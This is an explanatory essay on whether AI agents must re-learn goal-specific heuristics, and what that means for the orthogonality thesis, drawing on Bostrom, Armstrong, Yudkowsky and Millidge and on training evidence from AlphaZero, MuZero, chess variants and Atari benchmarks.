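# Re-learning heuristics for each new objective, and what it means for the orthogonality thesis

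## What problem do heuristics pose for the orthogonality thesis?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. A very capable machine could devote itself to curing diseases, calculating digits of pi or making paperclips. The name and the best-known wording come from *The Superintelligent Will*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). People who worry about advanced AI rely on the thesis because it implies that we can't count on a machine to be good just because it is very intelligent.

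This objection to the orthogonality thesis comes from the engineering of search, whereas most come from ethics. An agent with limited computing power can't examine every possible plan, so it needs shortcuts, or heuristics, and one that helps with one goal may be useless for another. If so, intelligence looks more like a collection of methods for achieving particular goals than a general ability that can serve any goal.

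### Some vocabulary, with chess

An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a chess program or the person playing against it. Its objective is what it aims at or what someone scores it on, which in chess is checkmate. A final goal is an objective the agent pursues for its own sake. For someone who plays only for the prize money, winning is a subgoal because it is a means to the money.

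Search means working through possible sequences of actions to see where they lead. In chess, for example, if White takes the bishop, Black retakes with the queen, and so on. A heuristic is a quick estimate that guides which options the search examines first. Beginners learn one when a teacher tells them that a queen is worth about nine pawns.

A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. In a chess position, it might give a knight move 60% and castling 25%. A value function estimates the future reward from a state, for instance that White will win about 70% of the time. Both can serve as heuristics, since a program can use the policy to pick moves worth examining and the value function to judge a position without playing the game to its end. Programs commonly acquire them by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a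 numerical reward and adjusts itself to make rewarded behaviour more likely. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

### What the thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. He allows some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not remain intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that he is talking about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might be hard in practice. His reasoning rests on the premise that intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal, and heuristics pose a problem for that premise.

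In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, like the wish to be much less efficient. Others are so complicated that they would make an agent that held them far less capable, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult. He sets these aside and argues only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, not that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops. But he also treats "intelligent" as a synonym for "efficient", meaning able to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources. On that definition, an agent that needs more computation than the universe can supply is not highly intelligent, however well it would perform.

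Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki entry that he edits, separates a weak form, which is an existence claim, from a strong one. His strong form is that wanting something for its own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of getting it. Suppose that aliens credibly offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a given policy would yield, or looking for a policy that yields a lot of them. Yudkowsky argues that an agent could therefore ask the same questions without being paid, because it wants paperclips, and need not be twisted or inefficient to do so. The strong form does not imply that an agent could achieve impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

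Yudkowsky does not require every design to accept every goal. One suitable design per goal is enough.

### The agent with a replaceable goal

The design that makes the orthogonality thesis look obvious has three parts. A world model M predicts the outcome M(p) of a plan p. An objective U gives each predicted outcome a score. A planner runs candidate plans through M and returns the one for which U(M(p)) is largest. Neither M nor the planner is built around a particular U, so an engineer can replace U without changing either.

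In chess, M is the rules for moving pieces and U gives 1 for checkmate. If U instead gives 1 to whichever side first loses everything except its king, the same program will try to lose its other pieces.

In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong describes the goal of such an agent as "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module". To prove the thesis for such an agent, he only has to point out that another utility function could replace the present one. He knows that neural networks and people are not built this way, and he argues for those cases separately, partly from the wide range of things that people have wanted.

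The purest version is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reward-seeker that works with any reward signal. No computer can run AIXI, and Armstrong grants that its computable relatives need incredible amounts of computing. Less idealised designs have had a similar problem. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an older copy of Yudkowsky's entry with readers' comments, the latest designs for self-examining agents in early 2017 could be given any goal, but their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements under consideration. If the computing time is 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, for example, increasing n from 5 to 6 raises it from about 4 billion steps to about 18 billion billion.

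### Why the planner needs help

Chess shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. If a player has about 30 legal moves each turn, looking ten turns ahead, five for each side, means examining 30¹⁰ lines of play, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. A computer that examined a hundred million lines a second would need 68 days to choose one move. Looking eleven turns ahead would take it more than five years.

Even after searching ten turns ahead, the planner would often have no basis for choosing a move. Most games don't end that soon, so an objective that scores only checkmate would give nearly every line a score of zero.

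Heuristics deal with both problems. A policy that keeps only the three most promising moves at each turn cuts the count to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A value function then scores the position at the end of each line, long before checkmate. But specifying a new U does not supply the estimates needed to pursue it. The rule that a queen is worth nine pawns is the opposite of what a player trying to lose pieces needs. Reversing its sign might fix that, but it would still be a poor guide for a player who wins by being first to move a king across the board. Some heuristics still work when the goal changes, because they reflect the environment more than the objective, but there is no reason to expect all of them to.

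So a planner that accepts any goal is too slow to count as intelligent in a large world, and any planner fast enough contains parts made for one goal. Jessica Taylor makes a version of this point in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She argues that perfect rationality is computationally intractable in a complex environment, so defending the orthogonality thesis by pointing to ideal maximisers assumes an extreme level of intelligence from the start. That dodges the question, because the thesis has to hold for agents that take computational shortcuts.

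A commenter on Arbital, addressed by others as Paul, made a similar complaint. The only robust argument he could see was that agents with unlimited computing are probably orthogonal, and nothing about efficiency follows from that. He also suggested a way the thesis could fail that resembles the problem of heuristics. Beyond some level of organisation, there may be no "generic" behaviour that an agent can direct at an arbitrary goal, and the goal would have to be built into the behaviour already. He offered this as one of several possibilities, and neither he nor anyone else in the exchange gave a proof.

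### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge makes the engineering case most fully in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). He starts from the three-part agent and asks why people who build reinforcement-learning systems so often build something else. His answer is that planning from scratch at every step takes an enormous amount of computation, so designers "amortize" it by doing the work during training and storing the results in a policy or a value function. The finished system can then act with little or no planning.

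An agent that relies on heuristics has learned what works for one objective. A policy learned for reward A may do very badly under reward B, and swapping the reward function no longer helps, because reward A has already shaped the part of the agent that chooses actions.

Millidge then extends the argument to the world model. A system that learns purely from reward, like the early deep Q-learning programs (neural networks that estimate the value of each available action), has no separate model of its surroundings. It learns only what helps it earn that reward, so it never learns details that were irrelevant to A, even if B depends on them entirely. This extension would not affect the chess example, since a programmer can write down the rules in full. It matters far more when a system has to learn how its world works.

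On this account, a fully flexible agent has to keep knowledge that is useless now in case it helps with a later goal, and give up shortcuts that exploit the structure of its present task. Millidge connects this with the no-free-lunch theorem, a result in optimisation theory that no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem supports the idea that specialising for some problems means doing worse on others, but it doesn't show how much worse. Its average includes problems with no structure, whereas real goals in a shared physical world probably have a lot of structure in common.

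His conclusion is more modest than his title. Architectures lie along a trade-off curve, with the fully separable planner at one end and the narrow specialist at the other, and both humans and current deep-learning systems are in between. He thinks the future might hold one fully general system, several general ones or a very large number of small specialists. The outcome depends on how steep the curve is at the level of ability in question, and he does not estimate that steepness.

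Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design from orthogonality at runtime, and calls only the second "expensive". Orthogonality in design means that somebody could construct an agent for any goal, while orthogonality at runtime means that one agent could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Several readers objected that the thesis had only ever been about design. Millidge accepted that he needed a better word, tried "well factoredness", and moved the distinction from a footnote into his main text. The distinction limits what his argument can show, because Bostrom and Armstrong need only that a paperclip-maker and a pi-calculator are each possible, not that one machine can switch quickly between the two goals.

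The wider dispute continues. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible but argues that keeping such a goal uses computation, because the agent must keep translating "paperclip" into its changing picture of physics. That computation would go towards keeping a goal, whereas heuristics raise the question of what resources an agent needs to become good at achieving one.

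### The general part may be the learner

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can concede that a fast searcher depends on heuristics, many of which fit one objective, and reply that the procedure that learns them can still be general. In a reinforcement-learning system, this procedure tries actions, collects reward and adjusts the network, and it need not contain anything about checkmate. With the ordinary rules of chess, it may produce a value function that assigns queens a high value. If training starts again with the version in which players try to lose their pieces, it may produce one that counts a queen as a disadvantage. The reward and the learning algorithm are therefore still separate, even though goal and machinery are not separate inside the trained player. This is meta-level generality, which means that one learning procedure can produce competence at many objectives, each after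 its own round of learning.

The reply fits Armstrong's existence claim closely. He says that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must believe, among other things, that there is some goal G that no pattern of reinforcement learning could ever train a highly efficient agent to follow. A policy that fails when someone swaps its reward is no evidence for this, because it shows only that one trained agent serves one goal badly, not what the same training process would have produced for G. Some engineering experience also supports the emphasis on learning. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare quote AI researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general-purpose methods end up working best as computing power grows. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

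Still, a learner that accepts any reward signal will not necessarily succeed with every one. It needs feedback that it can measure and that arrives often enough to learn from, and an objective that gives a reward once a century supplies almost none. Arbital also reports a worry of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's, though it cautions that its wording may not be right. He gave some significant probability to the idea that only certain goals can remain stable in powerful systems with limited computing, for example because internal retraining can properly supervise only goals that are direct functions of what the system senses. If he is right, the learner also works better with some goals than with others.

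Even where learning works, it has to be repeated for each new objective. The re-learning effort is the data, computation, time and human work that a system needs to become competent at one further objective. Millidge's trade-off would be a minor problem if this took a few hours on a rented machine, but a "general" learner that needed decades of experience for every new goal would be general mostly in theory. How much re-learning effort do existing systems need?

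Even if re-learning heuristics for each new objective proves very inefficient, that may not count against the thesis. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, a human whom aliens pay to make paperclips also has to learn how to make them. In the Arbital comments, he and Paul did not agree on how much inefficiency the thesis can tolerate. Yudkowsky suggested that a paperclip maximiser with 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any rival on equal resources would be enough. Paul had assumed that the gap must shrink toward zero as systems become more sophisticated.

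## What has to be learned again when the objective changes?

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the rules of each game but no strategic advice, so it had to learn all its heuristics itself. That makes it fairly easy to see which parts of the system depend on the objective.

### AlphaZero's loop

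Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network f with adjustable weights θ. Given a position s, it produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is the policy and v is the value, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move.

AlphaZero runs a tree search before each move instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. During training, each search consisted of 800 simulated continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and favours moves that have a high p, that have led to high values of v, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. At the end, the network evaluates the position reached. The search then returns π, a new set of probabilities based on how often it chose each move. Because the search looks ahead, π is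 usually a better guide than p.

The program plays both sides of a game by choosing moves from π. At the end, the rules give a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero then adjusts its weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the value estimate was. If v was 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term, summed over all the moves, is smallest when p matches π. Suppose there are two legal moves, and the network gave each 50% but the search settled on 70% and 30%. The term is then 0.69, and would fall to 0.61 if the network learned to give 70% and 30%. The last term discourages very large weights, and c sets how strongly. The improved network guides the next searches, which provide better targets for the network, and the cycle repeats.

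The objective enters this loop through z, so it affects v, which predicts z. It also affects π, because v guides the search that produces π, and p, which is trained to match π. One network outputs both v and p, so the objective can influence any of its weights.

If a player won by losing every piece, the rules for moving pieces, the search procedure and the formula for the training loss would all stay the same. But according to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero also knows from the start how to recognise the end of a game and score it. The search uses those scores whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game. The rulebook therefore describes both an environment and an objective, and only the part about how pieces move would survive a change of objective.

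AlphaZero relies heavily on its learned parts. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero's network makes up for the smaller number by concentrating the search on promising lines.

### A corridor with seven cells

A much smaller example shows what happens to a value function when the goal moves. An agent in a corridor of seven cells, numbered from left to right, can step to a neighbouring cell. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount is 0.9, so each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by 0.9. A cell three steps from the goal is therefore worth 0.9³, or about 0.73.

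| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with the goal in cell 7 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Value with the goal in cell 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

An agent that knows these values can act well with almost no planning, by stepping to whichever neighbour has the higher value. Now suppose it has learned the first row and someone moves the goal to cell 1. If it follows the old values, it steps right from each of cells 2 to 6, away from the goal. This happens even in cell 4, whose own value is still correct, because its neighbours' values are reversed. From cell 7 it can only step left to cell 6, where it follows the old values back to cell 7, so it moves between those two cells forever.

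The transitions have not changed. Stepping left from cell 5 still leads to cell 4, so a perfect model of the corridor would still be accurate. An agent with such a model could ignore its misleading values and look six moves ahead, which is far enough to find the new reward from anywhere in the corridor. It would have to check at most 64 sequences of moves. In chess, there are usually too many sequences to look far enough ahead to do without a value function.

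The agent could instead recompute the values by keeping cell 1 at 1 and repeatedly setting every other cell to 0.9 times the higher of its neighbours' values. Getting every value right takes six rounds starting from zeros and five starting from the old values, so the old heuristic saves only one round.

### When the model depends on the objective too

AlphaZero is given a perfect simulator of its game, while its successor, MuZero, has to learn its own model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three functions MuZero learns. The first turns observations, such as the image on a screen, into a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network. The second predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and a possible action. The third gives a policy and a value for each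 hidden state. A tree search like AlphaZero's can then use these functions to explore possible futures without running the real game.

Training runs the model forward for five imagined steps and penalises errors only in its predictions of reward, value and policy. The hidden state therefore need not correspond to the real state of the board or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it drastically reduces how much information the model has to store.

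Leaving out details that don't affect the current reward could be a disadvantage if the objective changes. Suppose the corridor contains a lamp that switches on and off, and the reward is in cell 7 whether or not the lamp is on. MuZero has no need to represent the lamp. If a new objective rewards the agent only for arriving when the lamp is on, the model may lack the information it now needs. Millidge made this point about systems that learn from reward without a model, and MuZero shows that having a model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The network could still learn to represent more than it needs, so experiments would have to determine what it actually represents.

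In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) compared the rewards that MuZero's learned models predicted with those that the real environments gave. They used three simple environments, training 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout.

The models predicted the results of the agent's own behaviour very accurately a step or two ahead, but less accurately further ahead. He and colleagues also tested them on every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the other two. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner can't discover a good policy if its model rates that policy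 as bad.

In the most relevant test, He et al. removed the heuristics from MuZero's search. They replaced its policy with one that treated all actions alike, and its value estimates with random play inside the model. Such a search can still find good actions when its model is the true environment. With MuZero's learned model, it worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. Restoring the policy improved results, apparently because it kept the search among actions whose consequences the model predicted well. So a different planner could not simply use MuZero's model by itself.

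These experiments never changed the reward, so they offer only indirect evidence about new objectives. A new objective usually calls for different behaviour, and the model is least reliable there. But this may be due more to a lack of experience than to the objective. A model that had learned to predict every pixel on the screen might also be wrong about actions the agent had rarely tried. He and colleagues suspect that such models would generalise better when data is scarce, but they leave that comparison to future work.

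### Nine new versions of chess

The closest thing to a direct test of changing the objective is a study of game design, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). To find out what chess would be like under different rules, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants, for a million training steps each, and asked the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik to study the games.

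Eight of the variants change which moves are legal. For example, one forbids castling, and another, Pawn-sideways, lets pawns step sideways. Because these variants alter the environment, they provide little evidence about what happens when only the objective changes. The ninth, Stalemate=win, alters only the scoring. Stalemate occurs when the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. It is a draw in ordinary chess, but in this variant the side that forces it wins. Every move still leads to the same position as in ordinary chess.

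To see how the variants affected the pieces' values, Tomašev and colleagues took 10,000 fast games of each variant and fitted a simple formula that predicted the outcome from the difference in the two sides' piece counts. They then expressed the values in pawns. Four of the results are below.

| Variant | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
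| Stalemate=win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Changing the scoring lowered the rook's value by 15% and the other pieces' values by 3% to 6%. One possible reason is that pawns became more valuable. Kramnik points out that a king and pawn can now beat a lone king in some positions that used to be drawn, and because piece values are measured in pawns, a stronger pawn lowers the relative value of everything else. Pawn-sideways had a far larger effect, reducing the other pieces' values by about 40% to 50%. The estimates are rough, and Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating them as a gold standard, but the difference between the two variants is too large to dismiss.

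The openings show the same pattern. Tomašev and colleagues measured how much one network's opening moves differed from another's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of log(P/Q), where P and Q are the probabilities that the first and second networks give to a sequence of the first network's moves. The divergence was 2.59 between classical chess and Stalemate=win, so a typical classical opening was about 13 times less likely under the Stalemate=win network. It was 24.23 between classical chess and Pawn-sideways, a factor of about 33 billion. Some of the smaller divergence may be due to chance, since two networks trained separately on the same rules would probably also differ a little.

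The study also estimates how much opening theory a player would need to relearn, measured by how many extra moves a classical player would have to consider to cover everything a specialist in the variant would. For Stalemate=win, the number starts at about zero and rises slowly as the opening proceeds, presumably because some positions now lead to different endgames.

Tomašev and colleagues describe AlphaZero's games with stalemate scored as a win as "at the first glance almost indistinguishable from those of classical chess". Kramnik agrees about the openings and middlegames but sees a significant difference in the endgame, where, for example, a king and two knights can now beat a lone king by stalemate. AlphaZero clearly learned the new scoring, since 37.2% of its decisive games ended in stalemate, though that figure is inflated because it often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate.

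Most of what a classical network knows would probably still be useful in Stalemate=win, but Tomašev and colleagues started from random weights. Their million steps are therefore an upper bound on the re-learning that the new objective required, since anyone with a classical network could discard it and train from scratch. The necessary amount may be much smaller, but the study doesn't show how much, because they didn't train any network starting from the classical one.

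In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tried that approach with other games. They trained AlphaZero-like networks on one game and copied the weights into a network for another, matching up inputs and outputs with the same meaning. For example, a part of the network that registered the positions of a player's pieces in one game would do the same in the next. Some pairs of games differed in their victory conditions, and others in the board or the pieces. They report that the copied network was useful immediately in several cases and helped after further training in others. They also say that transfer between games had previously had only limited success, and that training from scratch for each game was still the usual practice.

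### Do heuristics depend on the goal or the environment?

The chess variants bear on a disagreement among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some of them argue that useful heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. They point out that an office manager may have to find housing for a dozen guests one week and ship books abroad the next, often doing each job only once, which nobody could do if every task required a whole new set of heuristics.

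According to this argument, an environment has constraints that affect nearly any goal one might pursue in it. A person with very little free time should begin by looking for a gap in the calendar, whether planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. Money, the law and the laws of physics also constrain most goals. A heuristic based on one of these constraints remains useful when the goal changes.

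Problem relaxation also supports the argument, because it shows that a general method of making heuristics exists. The method drops some of a problem's constraints and uses the solution to the easier problem as a guide to the original. In a maze, for example, a planner can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a quick estimate of the distance still to go. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses such estimates to decide which paths to explore first. If the exit changes, it can calculate new estimates immediately, without training.

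One objection is that the heuristics in A* are extremely specific to the setting and the goal, and would have to be even more specialised in a more powerful system. Someone who wanted to redirect the search would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and it isn't clear how. Another objection is that training a system to pursue only one objective is likely to fill it with shortcuts that suit that objective alone. Defenders of relaxation answer that the method produces the new heuristic automatically, and that a system which must solve many subproblems on the way to its goal will need a search it can redirect.

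The corridor example supports both sides. The stored values were useless when the goal moved from one end to the other, as the sceptics would expect. But the values in both rows of the table follow the same simple rule, which is that a cell's value is 0.9 raised to the power of its distance from the goal. An agent that knew this rule would need only the goal's new position. The rule works for both goals because both are places. If the agent were instead rewarded for stopping after exactly ten moves, knowing its distance from any particular cell would not help it, and it would need a different heuristic.

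The chess variants give some support to the environmental view. Allowing pawns to move sideways disrupted the piece values and openings far more than changing the score for stalemate did. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) gives another example of heuristics that fail when the environment changes but the goal doesn't. In this small game, a version of AlphaZero trained with a brick in one position won all 100 games there against a conventional search program, then lost all 100 when the brick was somewhere else. Increasing its search to 1,000 simulations did not help. A version trained with two brick positions won every game in both settings.

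Stalemate=win changes the objective very little. Players still win by trapping the enemy king, and nearly everything that helps give checkmate also helps force stalemate. The version of chess in which players try to lose their pieces would be a much harder test, because it keeps nearly all of the environment, including which squares a queen attacks, but reverses what the pieces are worth. Tomašev and colleagues did not train on that version.

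Relaxation might not help much in that game. Ignoring the opponent's replies would show how quickly a player could offer each piece for capture, but not whether the opponent could avoid taking it. The rule in the corridor gives exact values because the problem is so simple. In chess, AlphaZero gets its much subtler estimates from self-play, and it would have to play many more games for a sufficiently different objective.

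## What did AlphaZero and MuZero pay to learn each game?

AlphaZero used one learning algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so nothing learned in one game carried over to the next. Their figures therefore show how much training each additional game takes when a general learner reuses only the algorithm.

### AlphaZero in 2017

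Self-play used most of the computing. Each run used tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's machine-learning chips. 5,000 first-generation TPUs played the games, while 64 second-generation TPUs adjusted the network's weights. A TPU-hour is one hour of work by one chip. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumption that all 5,000 self-play chips worked throughout each run.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
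|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Self-play TPU-hours | 45,000 | 60,000 | 170,000 |
| Chip time per game | 3.7 seconds | 9 seconds | 29 seconds |

The 64 training chips add only 576 TPU-hours for chess and 2,176 for Go, though an hour on a newer chip is not equivalent to an hour on an older one.

The chess training took only nine hours because thousands of chips were working at once. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero*, a DeepMind announcement, that a first-generation TPU runs a network roughly as fast as a Titan V, an off-the-shelf graphics card. On that basis, a single Titan V would have needed about five years to play the chess games and 19 years to play the Go games.

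Go took the most computing time to learn, even though AlphaZero played the fewest games of it. A search of 800 simulations took 200 milliseconds in Go and 40 in chess, and Go games usually last longer.

AlphaZero overtook the best existing programs before its training runs ended. It passed the chess program Stockfish after four hours, or 20,000 TPU-hours of self-play. It passed Elmo, the world-champion shogi program, in less than two hours, and AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after eight. The amount of training needed to learn a game therefore depends on how well the system has to play it, and has no obvious upper limit. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, for 3.1 million steps over 40 days, while each AlphaZero run lasted 700,000 steps.

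### A much higher figure for Go

The 2017 figures were preliminary. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full evaluation, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science* in December 2018. It again gave training times of about 9 hours for chess and 12 for shogi, but 13 days for Go instead of 34 hours. If all 5,000 self-play TPUs ran for 13 days, they used 1.56 million TPU-hours, about nine times the earlier figure. Go would then have taken about 35 times as many TPU-hours as chess, compared with about four times as many under the 2017 figures.

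The later Go run also lasted 700,000 steps, so each step took about nine times as long. The reduction to 16 training chips can't be the main reason, because chess took no longer than before. AlphaZero needed more hours to pass AlphaGo Lee (30 instead of 8) but fewer steps (74,000 instead of 165,000). This may be because it played more games for each training step, so the network had more to learn from.

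The match results show no sign that the extra computing made AlphaZero much stronger at Go. Both papers tested it against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games in 2017 and 61% of games in 2018. The two matches had different time limits, so the comparison is loose.

### MuZero and 57 Atari games

For each board game that MuZero learned, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,016 third-generation TPUs, 1,000 for self-play and 16 for training. They don't report how long training took for the board games, so MuZero's total TPU-hours can't be compared with AlphaZero's. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength after training on about 2.0 billion positions (a million steps of 2,048 positions each), while AlphaZero trained on about 2.9 billion (700,000 steps of 4,096 each).

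MuZero's figures are more complete for the 57 Atari 2600 games that researchers use as a standard test. Each game took 12 hours on 40 TPUs, or 480 TPU-hours. All 57 together took 27,360 TPU-hours, less than AlphaZero's self-play for chess alone, though on chips two generations newer. One reason for the lower total is that MuZero ran only 50 simulations per search in the Atari games, compared with 800 in the board games.

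Each Atari run used 20 billion frames of play. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is more than ten years of playing one game without a break.

A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, used only 200 million frames, a hundredth as many. It went back to old games and searched their positions again with the latest network, which often produced better targets for training. It also used each stored position about twice on average, whereas the original version used only about one in ten. Training still took 12 hours. Needing less experience might be useful for a robot that wears out as it practises, but it matters less for a video game that a computer can simulate easily.

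### The same budget, very different results

To compare scores across games, Schrittwieser and colleagues convert them to a common scale:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Scores are normalised so that random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. In Breakout, for example, random play scores 1.72 points, the human 30.47 and MuZero 864, so MuZero's normalised score is 2,999%. Across the 57 games, the median normalised score was 2,041% for MuZero and 731% for MuZero Reanalyze.

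MuZero failed completely in some games, which these medians don't show. It beat the human score in 51 games but fell short in the six below, although those runs had the same budget as the successful ones.

| Game | Random play | Human | MuZero | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0% |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 3% |
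| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 | 22% |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 | −11% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −101% |

In Skiing, where a score closer to zero is better, MuZero did much worse than random play. It scored 0 in Pitfall, slightly better than random play, which loses points. But these results depend partly on where the test begins. When Schrittwieser and colleagues started MuZero from positions that human players had reached, it fell below random play in Pitfall, rose just above it in Solaris, and still did very badly in Skiing.

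MuZero probably fails at Montezuma's Revenge because points are so rare. The player has to get past a series of hazards before scoring at all. More training of the same kind might not help, because MuZero averaged 0 over 1,000 test games, which suggests it wasn't making even slow progress.

Two earlier agents that don't plan ahead with a model, Ape-X and R2D2, did better than MuZero on some of these games. Ape-X scored 2,500 in Montezuma's Revenge and −10,790 in Skiing. R2D2 scored 3,787 in Solaris and beat the human score in Venture with 1,971, but it did as badly as MuZero in Skiing. Ape-X used 22.8 billion frames per game and R2D2 used 37.5 billion, which is more than MuZero used, but not vastly more. How hard an objective is to learn seems to depend a good deal on the algorithm.

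These results show that a learner that accepts any score can use its whole training budget and learn almost nothing useful. They don't identify the untrainable goal that Armstrong says a critic of the orthogonality thesis has to believe exists.

### What has to be paid again

The total cost of learning N games with one algorithm is

C(N) = F + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

F is the resources used to invent the algorithm, including the researchers' time and the resources used in failed experiments. Each c is the resources used to learn one game. Developers invent the algorithm once, so only the c terms measure re-learning.

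DeepMind had originally developed AlphaZero's method for Go, so most of the work in F was done before the method was applied to chess and shogi. DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings with an automatic procedure, but Silver and colleagues used the same AlphaZero settings for all three games. The 2017 paper lists one exception, the amount of random exploration, which depended on the typical number of legal moves. The 2018 article adds a second, the schedule for reducing the size of each weight adjustment. Each c therefore also includes a little human work.

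The AlphaZero and MuZero papers contain no estimate of F, but an invented figure shows how the average compute per game changes with the number of games. Suppose that developing MuZero took the equivalent of a million TPU-hours. Across 57 Atari games, the average would be about 18,000 TPU-hours per game, nearly all of it from development. Across 5,700 similar games, it would fall to about 655. It would never fall below 480, because MuZero learns each game from scratch and uses as much compute on the last as on the first. To lower that minimum, developers would have to let the system reuse what it had learned, or improve the algorithm, which would add to F but reduce the later c terms.

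The failures complicate this sum. MuZero used 480 TPU-hours on Montezuma's Revenge without learning to play it well. If researchers have to invent a new exploration method for that game, the work could count towards F, because the method may help elsewhere, or towards the game's own c, because the game made it necessary. If most new objectives needed an invention like this, it would make little sense to call the algorithm general. MuZero reached the human score in 51 of the 57 games without one, but researchers had been developing methods on these same games for years, so the games may be unusually favourable examples.

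The c terms also cover more than a change of objective. Shogi has a different board and different pieces from chess, and each Atari game has its own world and its own scoring. Much of the 60,000 TPU-hours for shogi may have gone into learning how the game works. An agent that already knew its environment and only needed a new goal might need much less compute, as the chess variant that changed only the score for stalemate suggests.

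### How the cost has fallen

Since the original AlphaZero and MuZero runs, researchers have reduced both the experience and the computing that such systems need. The clearest record of the reduction in experience comes from Atari agents that all had 200 million frames per game. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) lists their median scores. DQN, an early deep-learning agent from 2015, reached 79% of the human level, Rainbow reached 231% in 2018, and an improved MuZero Reanalyze had reached 1,047% by 2021. The same amount of play now leads to far more skill, though not all of the gain comes from better learning rules, because the agents also differ in network size and in how often they reuse old experience.

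Hessel and colleagues' agent, Muesli, reached 1,041% without MuZero's deep search and with no clear loss in performance. It learns a model much like MuZero's but looks only one step ahead in it during training. It then acts directly from its policy, so it runs about as fast as agents that don't plan. Skipping deep search also saved computing on a small 9×9 Go board, but there Muesli played clearly worse than a similar agent that used it. Letting Muesli search during test games, but not during training, recovered part of the difference.

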